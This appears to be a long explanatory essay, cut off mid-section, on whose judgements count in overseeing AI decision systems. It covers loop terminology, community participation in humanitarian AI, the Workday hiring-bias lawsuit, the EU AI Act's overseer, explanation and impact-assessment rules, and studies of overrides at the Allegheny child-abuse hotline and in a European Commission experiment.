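# Whose judgements count in human and community oversight of AI systems

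## What it means for a judgement to count in AI oversight

Employers, banks, public agencies and aid organisations use AI systems to help decide who gets an interview, a loan or a food ration. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. A second tradition, participatory AI, asks the people a system affects to help design and govern it. Both rely on people's judgements about what a system has done or ought to do, but organisations differ widely in whose judgements they consider and what they let those judgements change.

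In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, a company that sells hiring software, claiming that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026). A federal judge has refused to dismiss the discrimination claims (Sellers, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, 2026), but the court has yet to rule on whether the software discriminated.

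Six parties might have a view on one such rejection. Workday is the provider, the organisation that develops or markets the system. The employer is the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The employer may also have an overseer, a person it formally assigns to monitor the tool and, where permitted, to overrule or stop it. The recruiter who opens a ranked list of candidates is the end user, and may also be the overseer. Mobley is the decision subject, a person the system helps to make a decision about. The affected community here consists of the older, Black and disabled applicants whose applications pass through the same software.

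### In, on and over the loop

An AI system is commonly said to have a "human in the loop" when a person reviews, approves or corrects its output before that output takes effect. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase to three fields. In aviation, the human is a user who must prevent unintended harm. In the debate over autonomous weapons, the human authorises consequential actions, and in machine learning, the human's responses are used for further training. A pilot and a data labeller can therefore both be "in the loop" while having almost no powers in common.

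Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, replace the spatial picture with a causal one. On their stricter definition, a person is in the loop, acting as a "gate", when the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop, acting as a "switch", when the system produces decisions by default but the person can prevent, modify or override them. They illustrate the difference with an older scale of automation levels, where the computer carries out its suggestion at level five if the human approves, and at level six unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. If the human falls asleep, nothing happens at level five, but at level six the computer carries out its suggestion.

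People on the loop also intervene at different times. Someone watching a dashboard can stop a decision before it takes effect, while someone who reads the logs every week can only change how the system treats later cases. Baum and Laux add an anticipatory kind of control, in which a person sets limits on the system's actions before it runs and revises them after seeing how it behaves.

"Over the loop" has no settled meaning. Some writers use it for a person who sets a system's goals and limits without watching individual outputs, which comes close to anticipatory control. This use also resembles "human-in-command", which means that people have ultimate authority over a system. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) takes that term from EU guidance of 2019. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework, however, uses "over the loop" for a supervisor who can take control while the system is running. Baum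 and Laux would describe that supervisor as "on the loop".

A recruiter's role in oversight depends on the decision. A recruiter who chooses whom to invite for interview is in the loop for invitations, because nobody gets one otherwise. But a candidate far down the ranking may be rejected simply because nobody opens their file. The recruiter is at most on the loop for that rejection, since they could open the file. An employer could therefore truthfully say that a human makes every hiring decision, even if most rejections happen by default.

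Being in the right position is also not enough. A person who must click "approve" every time, and does so without genuine judgement, is in the loop under Baum and Laux's definition but provides no oversight. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that the phrase "human in the loop" suggests a safety that the dominant deployed decision systems lack, and they compare its use to greenwashing.

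### Community in the loop

An organisation's own staff can fill all these positions. The CDAC Network, an alliance that works on communication with people caught up in humanitarian crises, wants to change that. CDAC's executive director, McElhinney, remarks in the February 2026 article *Community-in-the-loop* that the human in the loop "could simply be a technical advisor at headquarters". CDAC proposes an alternative called community in the loop, in which people affected by an AI system take part in its design, deployment and oversight.

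CDAC's work so far is modest. In December 2024 it worked with FilmAid Kenya and trained local facilitators to hold focus groups with 193 people in Kakuma refugee camp and the Kalobeyei settlement in Kenya. *SAFE AI Framework* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise as a structured pilot, not a deployment, and says that it depended on trust FilmAid had built in the camp over years. One participant argued that refugees should have a part in decisions because "we refugees are the ones affected". The research also found that in earlier consultations, organisations had sometimes ignored what people said. According to McElhinney, the refugees' reflections on trust, and on who bears the consequences when systems fail, shaped the foundations of CDAC's guidance. This influence on guidance falls some way short of influence on a working system.

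*SAFE AI Tools and Guidance* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026), written by CDAC, the Alan Turing Institute and the consultancy Humanitarian AI Advisory with UK government funding, sorts uses of AI into three tiers of risk. Internal, advisory uses need little community involvement. Systems that shape operational decisions need targeted involvement, and for systems that directly affect people's access to aid, protection or information, co-design with the community is "mandatory". The guidance recommends that organisations approach communities before deciding to use AI, so that refusing it remains possible, and pay participants for their time. It also recommends giving communities the authority to require that a system pause or stop at formal checkpoints.

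The word "mandatory" overstates the force of CDAC Network's *SAFE AI* framework, whose disclaimer says it creates no binding obligations. *SAFE AI* lists a revised version from August 2026 and still describes independent assurance as the next step. Its tools also ask each organisation to define how much control the community will have and to be clear about which decisions it cannot share, so the organisation that would give up power also sets the limits on what it gives up. McElhinney and colleagues acknowledge that consultation happens in the humanitarian sector but co-design mostly does not.

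### Five places to lose a judgement

The complaint from Kakuma was that organisations asked for people's judgements and then ignored them, at the very end of the process. Judgements can also be lost earlier, so it helps to separate the process into five stages.

Admission determines who can give a judgement at all. AI systems often make inferences about people who have never used them or supplied any data. As McElhinney and colleagues point out, the community in a co-design workshop may therefore differ from the population the system affects. Organisers can also fall back on proxy participation, consulting professionals or organisations in place of the affected people they are assumed to represent.

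The format for giving a judgement limits what people included in oversight can say. A recruiter whose screen offers only "accept" and "reject" cannot record that the job description was the problem. The form in which people express a judgement also affects whether others believe them. Styles, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interrogative Reasoning and the Problem with the "Human in the Loop"* that communities often recognise harm early, but that institutions dismiss their accounts as anecdotal, emotional or premature until the harm is widespread.

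At the aggregation stage, a procedure called the aggregation rule combines many people's judgements into one label, score or decision. If seven of nine people call a message harmless and the other two find it threatening, a majority vote labels it "harmless", and that label does not show that two people disagreed.

Authority concerns what the combined result can do. *Power, governance, and accountability in humanitarian artificial intelligence* argues that in aid work, consultation workshops and validation exercises are not enough if outsiders still decide which model to use, how much risk to accept and what to buy. The last stage, response, concerns whether anyone has to act on the judgement or at least explain why they didn't.

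At every stage, a judgement counts if a different judgement could have led to a different decision. More formally, let D(j, x) be the decision that results from one person's judgement j and everything else that affects the decision, x. Then j counts if D(j′, x) differs from D(j, x) for some alternative judgement j′ and some realistic state of x.

A judgement can count without changing the outcome, as long as it could have changed it. In a nine-to-nothing vote, no single voter changed the outcome, but each vote counted because it would have decided the matter if the others had split four to four. The route to changing the outcome must also be realistic, since almost any remark might alter something through a long enough chain of accidents. The test should therefore cover only routes that an organisation's rules and ordinary practice leave open. A reviewer who approves everything by habit fails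 this test because, although the click is necessary, there is no judgement behind it that could have been different.

Applied to the rejected applicant, the test gives uneven results.

| Party | What a different judgement could have changed | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | How the software scores and ranks applicants | Yes, where the employer uses the feature and relies on its results |
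| Employer | Whether to switch the feature on, and how to configure it | Yes |
| Overseer | Whether to overrule or stop the tool | Only if the employer has appointed one with that power |
| Recruiter | Whom to invite | Yes for the files the recruiter opens |
| Applicant | Nothing at the time of rejection | Not then; possibly later, through a court |
| Affected community | Nothing at the time of rejection | Not then; possibly later, through a group lawsuit |

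Workday disputes the provider's row. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that, in filings of 10 November 2026, the company called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday says that two different companies built the three features at issue and that each customer switches them on and configures them. That may be a good legal argument, but a provider's judgement can count in a decision the provider did not make. If a low match score keeps a recruiter from opening a file, the people who designed the score had a part in the rejection. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people in the age discrimination group. If it did not score a particular applicant, the provider's judgement did not count in that applicant's case.

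The lawsuit runs through the same stages. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, which the court provisionally allowed to proceed as a group claim in May 2025. To be admitted, a person must show that the software "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them, which is hard for applicants to do alone because the employer or vendor probably holds the evidence. Workday has asked the court to break up the group, which would undo the aggregation. A court has binding power, meaning that the deploying body cannot lawfully ignore its decisions, but it moves slowly. The hearing on a class action will take place in March 2027, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), about four years after Mobley sued.

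### How much say: Arnstein and Fung

The test gives a yes or a no, so it does not measure how much power a participant has. Planners and political scientists studied that question long before AI. In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on citizen participation in its urban programmes, published "A Ladder of Citizen Participation". The ladder has eight rungs. On the bottom two, manipulation and therapy, officials use meetings to win people over or to "cure" them of their complaints, and Arnstein did not regard these as participation. On the next three, informing, consultation and placation, people may hear and be heard but cannot make anyone act, and Arnstein called these tokenism. Citizens hold a real share of the decision only on the top three rungs: partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

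Arnstein illustrated the article with a French student poster that conjugates "to participate" (I participate, you participate, and so on) and ends with "they profit". *Power to the People?* (2022) opens its history of participation with the same lines and treats them as a warning to AI developers, because earlier waves of enthusiasm for participation often left power where it had been. In a review of nine projects, *The Right to AI* (2025) notes that it is contested whether participatory AI does better. On Arnstein's ladder, the Kakuma focus groups were consultation, because people gave views but the organiser kept the whole decision. A community that could make an aid agency switch off a system would be on one of the top three rungs.

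In a 2006 article, "Varieties of Participation in Complex Governance", Archon Fung objected that the ladder measures how much influence people have but also treats more influence as better, when in some settings an advisory role suits the public well. Fung proposed three questions instead. The first is who takes part, which ranges from expert administrators through randomly selected citizens to anyone who turns up. The second is how participants communicate and reach decisions, which ranges from listening in silence to stating preferences, bargaining or deliberating. The third is how much authority they have, which ranges from only educating themselves, through giving advice, to direct control.

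These questions cover four of the five stages. The "who" question is about admission, the "how" question is about expression and aggregation, and the last question is about authority. None of them covers response, although an advisory panel is in a much better position if its advice must receive a written answer than if that advice can be ignored.

Fung's approach is useful for reading descriptions that make participation sound grander than it is. Measure, a Texas organisation, ran a programme called Communities in the Loop with the city of Austin in 2025 and 2026. Styles, who founded Measure, and colleagues report that about 409 residents took part in five meetings as "cogovernors". The organisers condensed what residents said into public briefs, which informed recommendations on the city's AI policy. Under Fung's third question, this counts as advice. The essay identifies no city decision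 that changed as a result, so on its evidence the residents' judgements reached the authority stage, but their effect beyond it is unknown.

### Three grounds for a say

Neither the test nor the ladder settles who ought to count. People usually argue that someone should have a say in AI oversight because that person is affected, knows something relevant, or has to answer for the result.

The Kakuma participant appealed to being affected, which requires no special knowledge. If a system shapes someone's access to food or work, that person has a claim to help shape the system. But it is hard to decide who counts as affected. Robert Goodin pointed out in "Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives" (2007) that who is affected depends on what gets decided, which nobody knows in advance. To be safe, one would have to include everyone who might be affected by any option, which can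 mean nearly everybody. In hiring, the group includes both the rejected applicant and the person who got the job, who would lose it under a different ranking. Still, this is mainly a problem for borderline cases, and it gives no reason to leave out a person whose application the system has rejected.

Expertise supports a say for a different reason, which is that decisions go better when people who understand the matter take part. The expert is traditionally a radiologist or an engineer, but McElhinney and colleagues extend the idea to communities, who can spot a mistranslation in their own language or an error that drops certain households from an aid list. But the philosopher David Estlund argued in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that knowing better does not by itself entitle anyone to rule: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" The argument from expertise also has a practical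 weakness. If communities have a say because they supply useful information, they lose that say once the developer can get the information some other way. McElhinney and colleagues recognise this, and insist that involving people to build a better system is not the same as giving them authority over it.

Organisations tend to find answerability the most natural ground for deciding whose judgement counts. On this view, whoever takes the blame should have control, because it is unfair to blame people for what they could not prevent and because the prospect of blame makes them careful. The law relies on this idea when it gives duties to overseers. But an organisation can assign blame without giving control. Gaube and colleagues warn of oversight that gives people the responsibility to prevent harm but not the agency to do it. The reverse also happens. If the courts eventually accepted in full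 that Workday made none of the decisions, its design choices would still shape the rankings wherever employers switched the features on, but it would not have to answer for any of the rejections.

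## Whom the law appoints to oversee AI systems

The EU's AI Act puts the argument from answerability into law. It requires organisations that use AI systems it classes as high-risk to assign particular people to oversee them. EU legislators adopted the Act in 2024. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended it and postponed most of the duties on high-risk systems.

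A system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III lists the uses, which include hiring, credit scoring and border control, and Annex I lists product safety laws, such as those on medical devices. Software that ranks job applicants, like the software in Mobley's case, falls under Annex III. If a provider concludes that its Annex III system poses no significant risk, the Act does not require an overseer, but the provider must document that conclusion and register the system. The provider cannot claim this exemption if the system profiles people, as software that ranks applicants usually does.

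### The provider builds the controls, the deployer picks the person

The Austrian regulator RTR, in *Deployer obligations*, explains how the Act divides the work: providers supply the tools for oversight, and deployers assign the people who use them. The provider's half is in Article 14. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, the provider must deliver the system in such a way that overseers can:

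- understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it well enough to notice when something goes wrong;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

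Overseers need these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", so people can dispute how much a given system must offer. Nothing on the list requires a person to approve each decision. An overseer who is on the loop, in Baum and Laux's sense, would satisfy Article 14, so most rejections of job applicants could still happen by default. The list also concerns single outputs and the running of the system. An overseer who thinks the employer should not rank applicants by software can act on that view under Article 14 only by declining to use the ranking case by case.

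The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires deployers to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", but does not define these terms. Competence presumably includes knowing the work well enough that a recruiter, for example, can tell a poor match from an unusual career. Authority is harder to define. A recruiter who needs a manager's agreement to overrule the software's ranking has an override button but arguably lacks the authority to use it.

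Article 26 also leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources and activities. The employer therefore decides who the overseer is, whom that person reports to and how long they get for each file. The provider has some indirect influence, because it identifies the oversight measures and writes the instructions for use. Workers, applicants and regulators have no formal part in the choice.

The 2026 amendment left Articles 14 and 26 unchanged but weakened a related duty. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. They now only have to "take measures to support" that knowledge, and need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. Overseers of high-risk systems still need training under Article 26, but their colleagues, who may be the first to notice the software behaving oddly, have a weaker claim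 to training.

An inspector would have trouble judging whether an overseer is any good. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist could confirm that an overseer exists, attended a course and has a stop button. Testing whether that person catches errors would require someone to feed the system known errors and count how many the overseer catches. The amended Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, which could settle how much testing regulators expect.

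### Two people to confirm a face match

The Act has a stricter rule for systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces on camera footage with a database. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover systems that only check whether someone is who they claim to be, such as passport gates.

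A second person adds less when the two tend to make the same mistakes. If each misses a false match with probability *p* and their errors are independent, both miss it with probability *p*², so a miss rate of 20% for one person becomes 4% for the pair. But both look at the same two photographs and know that the software has reported a match, so their errors will probably be correlated. With correlation ρ, the chance that both miss it is *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*). For the same 20% miss rate, that is 12% if ρ is 0.5.

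The Act does little to keep the two people apart beyond using the word "separately". Its recitals, the explanatory notes at the front of an EU law, allow both to come from the same organisation. One of them may be the person operating the system, according to the recital text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

The two-person rule has a large exception. In law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, EU or national lawmakers can drop it where they consider it disproportionate. A false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a refused claim for protection, so the people with most to lose from an error may have only one person checking the match.

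Police face a different kind of check when they use such a system on recorded material to search for a particular suspect, because somebody outside the deployer has binding power over a single use of the system. Article 26 requires police to get authorisation from a court, or from an administrative authority whose decisions are binding, beforehand or within 48 hours. They do not need it for the first identification of a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. If the court or authority refuses, the police must stop the search at once and delete the personal data linked to it.

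### What workers, applicants and complainants get

An employer must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. Deployers of Annex III systems must also tell people when the system makes or helps make decisions about them. That would help applicants like those joining the case against Workday, who have to show that its software assessed them. But the notice does not have to include the overseer's name or a way to reach that person.

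The AI Act lets member states keep or adopt rules that are more favourable to workers, and encourage collective agreements that do the same, according to *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. In Germany, for example, works councils already have a right of co-determination over technical devices that monitor employees' behaviour or performance. An employer there may have to negotiate over a system that the AI Act would only require it to announce.

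A person affected by a decision can ask for an explanation. The European Commission's text of *Article 86* covers decisions that a deployer bases on output from most Annex III systems, if they have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must clearly explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. An applicant might learn that a low match score had kept their file at the bottom of the list, but Article 86 does not entitle them to have anyone look at the file again.

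Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, even if the system did not affect them personally. The authority must take the complaint into account in its surveillance work, according to the wording in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*. Article 85 does not oblige it to reply. The European Parliament's negotiating position of June 2023 would have required the authority to tell complainants about the progress and outcome of their complaint, but the final text omits that duty.

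Under the 2026 amendment, a national authority can ask the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, to look into a system that only the AI Office supervises. Within four months, the AI Office must either announce that it will act or explain why it won't.

### Affected people in the impact assessment

*Article 27* requires some deployers to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. It applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score people's credit or to price life and health insurance. It does not cover ordinary private employers, so most job applicants would get no such assessment.

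Under Article 27, the deployer describes how, when and how often it will use the system. It lists the categories of people the system is likely to affect, the specific risks to them, the arrangements for human oversight, and what it will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. It sends the results to the market surveillance authority. Article 27 does not require the deployer to speak to anyone in the categories it lists, so a welfare office could write that single parents face a risk of wrongful investigation without consulting any of them.

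The law nearly required many deployers to consult outsiders before an AI system went live. The Commission's original proposal of 2021 contained no fundamental rights assessment for deployers. Parliament's position of June 2023 added one that also covered private employers, and it required deployers other than small and medium-sized companies to involve representatives of the affected groups "to best extent possible". Parliament had in mind equality bodies, consumer agencies, data protection agencies and social partners (unions and employers' associations), among others, and would have given them six weeks to respond. Much of this would have been proxy participation, but deployers would still have received an outside judgement.

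In the final Act, only a recital mentions the idea, saying that deployers "could involve" such representatives. The workplace rule also became weaker. Parliament wanted employers to consult workers' representatives with a view to reaching an agreement, but Article 26 only requires employers to inform them. Duties to consult under other EU and national labour laws remain.

The AI Office must write a questionnaire that deployers can use for the assessment. Under the amended Article 27, its template should be simplified, may be automated, and should let deployers refer to a data protection impact assessment they have already done. The questionnaire is meant to help deployers meet their duties under Article 27, which don't include consultation, so a deployer could presumably complete it without consulting anyone outside its organisation.

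The cross-reference may still let in some outside views. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires organisations carrying out a data protection impact assessment to seek the views of the people whose data they use, or of their representatives, "where appropriate". This duty is weak, but stronger than anything in Article 27. Member states could also go further. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets a minimum for public authorities, and that national authorities may scrutinise systems more rigorously before using them.

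### What applies now

Very little of this is in force. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products.

| Who | What the Act provides | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer | Tools to understand, override and stop the system; competence, training, authority and support | 2 December 2027 for Annex III; 2 August 2028 for Annex I |
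| Workers and their representatives | Notice before the employer uses the system | The same dates |
| Decision subject | Notice that an Annex III system is in use | 2 December 2027 |
| Decision subject | Explanation of a decision | Formally 2 August 2026, but doubtful before 2 December 2027 |
| Affected groups | A description in the impact assessment | 2 December 2027 |
| Anyone | A complaint to the authority | 2 August 2026 |

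The right to an explanation, in Article 86, is outside the postponed part of the Act, and Austria's Sozialministerium told consumers in its *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) that the right would begin on 2 August 2026. But the right applies to decisions that rely on high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. A deployer could therefore argue that no system counts as high-risk until December 2027.

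The right to complain has a similar gap. According to the law firm Reed Smith, regulators can now enforce the bans on certain AI practices, the rules on general-purpose models, the AI literacy duty and the transparency rules. Someone could complain today about a prohibited system, but a complaint that an employer has appointed no overseer would fail because the employer does not yet have to appoint one.

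Older systems may be exempt for even longer. If a provider lawfully put a high-risk system on the market before the new dates, the Act applies to it only once its design changes significantly. Until then, the provider can keep selling new copies of the same model. A private employer could therefore buy hiring software in 2028 and have no duty under the Act to appoint an overseer, provided the software was on the market before December 2027 and its design has not changed significantly since. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

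The EU's stated reason for the delay is that companies lacked the technical standards they needed to comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, which its research service updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had by then published one standard, on quality management. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and complains that the amendment only bought time. For decision subjects, the delay means sixteen more months in which Annex III systems operate without a duty to provide an overseer.

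### Human intervention under the GDPR and UK law

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, gives people in the EU a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, the law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to. Where a contract or consent is the basis, the person can still obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

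The GDPR, unlike the AI Act, lets the decision subject call for a human, but only when the decision was based "solely" on automated processing. If a recruiter looks at the ranking and then rejects someone, the employer can say that a human decided and that Article 22 doesn't apply. An organisation can therefore reduce what decision subjects can demand afterwards by claiming more human involvement at the start. Article 86 of the AI Act partly closes this gap because it also covers decisions that a person takes with the help of AI, although it offers only an explanation. *The right to obtain an explanation of the decision-making procedure* examines how the two provisions interact.

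European data protection authorities recognised early that token human involvement could be used to avoid Article 22. Their joint guidance discounts such involvement and expects the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to grant a loan. A scoring company in that position cannot claim that only the lender made a decision. Workday makes a similar claim in California.

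The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote its rules on automated decisions. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and ministers may make regulations about what counts as meaningful. It relaxes the limits on such decisions where they don't use sensitive data, but people can still obtain human intervention and contest the result. The UK has no general equivalent of the EU's AI Act. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* counts at least 13 regulators with some responsibility for AI and none dedicated to it.

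In a report of 14 September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wrote that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" (quoted in Crick 2026, *Human rights in the loop*), because a reviewer who sees the system's answer first may simply adopt it. The committee therefore wants reviewers who are informed and independent enough to reach an objective view of their own. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers also need permission to act on that view and enough time to do so.

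The committee also called for an AI Bill and an independent statutory oversight body. The government's deadline for responding has passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

### A checker whom the deployer chooses

There is a good case for giving the job to trained staff. They can see a decision in time to stop it, and they can lawfully open files that an outsider could not. A rejected applicant sees one result, but an overseer who sees thousands might notice that the software keeps marking down people with career breaks. Naming someone also makes it harder for an organisation to blame the computer, because an inspector has a person to question. The AI Act enforces this arrangement with fines on deployers that breach Article 26, of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

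The law lets the deployer choose its own overseer, which can discourage the overseer from intervening. An employer that bought ranking software to save recruiters' time can appoint a recruiter as overseer, judge that recruiter on how many vacancies they fill, and move them to another post if they overrule the ranking too often. Even without bad faith on anyone's part, the recruiter may learn which interventions cause them trouble. In a 2022 review of 41 policies on human oversight, which Crick summarises, Ben Green also warns that people often cannot do the oversight such policies expect of them, and that their presence can make a flawed system look safe. The next section describes a European Commission experiment on how overseers behave in practice.

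Article 26 requires overseers to have competence, training, authority and support. It does not require them to be independent, which the Joint Committee listed alongside being informed. The GDPR, by contrast, protects the data protection officer, whom many organisations must appoint and who may be an employee. The organisation may not instruct the officer on how to do the job or dismiss or penalise them for doing it, and the officer reports to the highest level of management. The AI Act gives AI overseers no comparable protection.

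Stronger protection would make overseers freer to disagree with their employer, but the employer would still choose them. Some US cities give the decision to people outside the organisation, through ordinances that require the elected council's approval for surveillance technology. In a more modest model, German workplace safety law lets an employer choose its own company doctor and safety specialists but requires the works council's consent to appoint or dismiss them. A similar rule for AI overseers would keep a trained employee in the post and give the people subject to the system a say in who holds it. It would do less for job applicants, who have no works council.

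## What reviewers change when they can overrule an AI system

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to make it possible for reviewers to override an AI system, which means departing from its recommendation. An override can make the decision better or worse. One of the best-studied workplaces for overrides is the child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where researchers have sat beside staff and watched them make decisions.

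### One report at a child abuse hotline

Hotline staff decide whether to "screen in" a report, which means sending someone to investigate the family, or screen it out. Since August 2016 they have had the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that scores each report from 1 (lowest risk) to 20. State law requires an investigation of any report that alleges abuse as the statute defines it, so the score only matters for the remaining reports, which mostly concern neglect.

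*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes a caseworker observed in July 2021 handling a referral from a judge. A child had appeared at a juvenile probation hearing, and the judge had ordered the agency to look into the family. The family had several earlier reports and had used public behavioural health services more than 50 times, so the caseworker expected a high score from the algorithm, which gave 20. The caseworker still wanted to screen the report out, because the child was already in custody and an investigation would achieve nothing.

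The screen showed no reasons for the score of 20. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) reports that it shows only a number or a message that screening in or out is mandatory. The tool's designers and administrators told staff little about the model because they feared staff would adjust the data to get the score they wanted. Staff improvised by betting on what a score would be, or by running the tool with and without a particular relative and comparing the results.

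A caseworker can only make a recommendation, and a supervisor makes the final decision. Kawakami and colleagues watched two supervisors make 14 of these decisions in an hour and a half, a little over six minutes each. When the score is 18 or more, the tool's default is to investigate, and supervisors must write down a reason only if they disagree.

An internal analytics team also meets monthly to discuss how often staff depart from the default, and some staff believed they had exceeded an unspoken limit on overrides in certain months. One said that "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". Some admitted to agreeing with a high score against their own judgement. The written reasons for overrides were also supposed to serve as feedback on the tool, but staff said the replies mostly explained why the score had been right, and several had stopped trying to give feedback. The investigators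 who visit families never see the score. They sometimes complained to supervisors about pointless cases, and the supervisors found it hard to explain why they had sent those cases.

A reviewer's judgement does count at this hotline, but the procedure makes disagreeing with the score harder than agreeing, even for a reviewer who doesn't trust it at all.

### The Joint Research Centre experiment

The hotline's staff have information about a family that the model does not. In a 2023 experiment, the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, tested whether human oversight stops an AI system from discriminating when reviewers have no such advantage. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

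The team first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to serve as applicants whose real performance it could measure. As job applicants, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. As loan applicants, they received experimental money worth about €4.30, which tripled, and then chose how much to repay.

Next, the team trained models to predict which applicants would perform in the top 30%. The "generic" models, one for hiring and one for lending, used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. Both strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality, because the team had tried specialist software and could not get satisfactory results when correcting for both biases together. Leaving them out reduced accuracy from over 91% to 84.5%. The fair models may still have reflected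 gender to some extent, since income can partly stand in for it.

Finally, 1,411 hiring and banking professionals chose between the applicants in each of 12 pairs. 460 professionals decided alone, 474 had a fair model to advise them, and 477 had a generic one. The screen showed both applicants side by side, with a grade for each characteristic, an overall grade, and a box to tick under each applicant. The researchers told the generic group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate, and told the fair group that relying on the model would not. Participants earned more if an applicant they had chosen had performed well, so they had a reason to take good advice.

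Participants mostly didn't follow the AI's advice. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, when chance would have given 50%. (In a conference abstract on the same study, Gaudeul and colleagues report that people followed the advice 55% of the time overall.) Participants were no more likely to follow the fair models than the discriminatory ones, despite the warning. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice, but they earned no more than the people who had no AI.

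The advice nevertheless changed whom participants chose. Without AI, they favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. With a fair model, the bias against men disappeared but the bias against Italians remained. With a generic model, they discriminated against both women and Italians.

Advice that people largely ignored could still reverse a bias, because a weak influence adds up if it always points the same way. Suppose reviewers would otherwise choose 50 men and 50 women, but a system's grades lead them to choose a man instead of a woman in five cases. They then choose 55 men and 45 women, even though 95 of the 100 choices are the same. An auditor who looked only at how often reviewers disagreed with the system would find plenty of disagreement and might conclude that oversight was working.

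Before the task, participants stated what kinds of applicant they favoured, and they later chose those kinds more often. The team had worried that even a fair model might help biased people discriminate by giving them a neutral baseline from which to adjust. It found no sign of this. Stated preferences had about the same influence whether participants had a fair model, a generic one or none.

Interviews and workshops with 13 of the participants help explain why. They saw themselves as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They put the company's interests ahead of their own idea of fairness when the two conflicted, and followed discriminatory recommendations that suited its norms and goals. They also thought they could judge "soft" qualities better than any AI system. They asked for guidance on when to override recommendations and complained that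 they never learned whether their decisions had been right.

The interviews suggest that if deployers choose their own overseers, a loyal employee may see discrimination and do nothing about it. This evidence is limited, because there were only thirteen volunteers and the experiment put only a few euros at stake. The Commission's researchers conclude in EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) that individual overseers are not enough. They want organisations to monitor the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions continuously and to show decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

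### Twenty points against nine in Allegheny

Cheng and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion about the hotline. They found that the gap between Black and white children's chances of being investigated was 9 percentage points when staff made the decisions using the tool, but would have been 20 points if the tool had decided alone.

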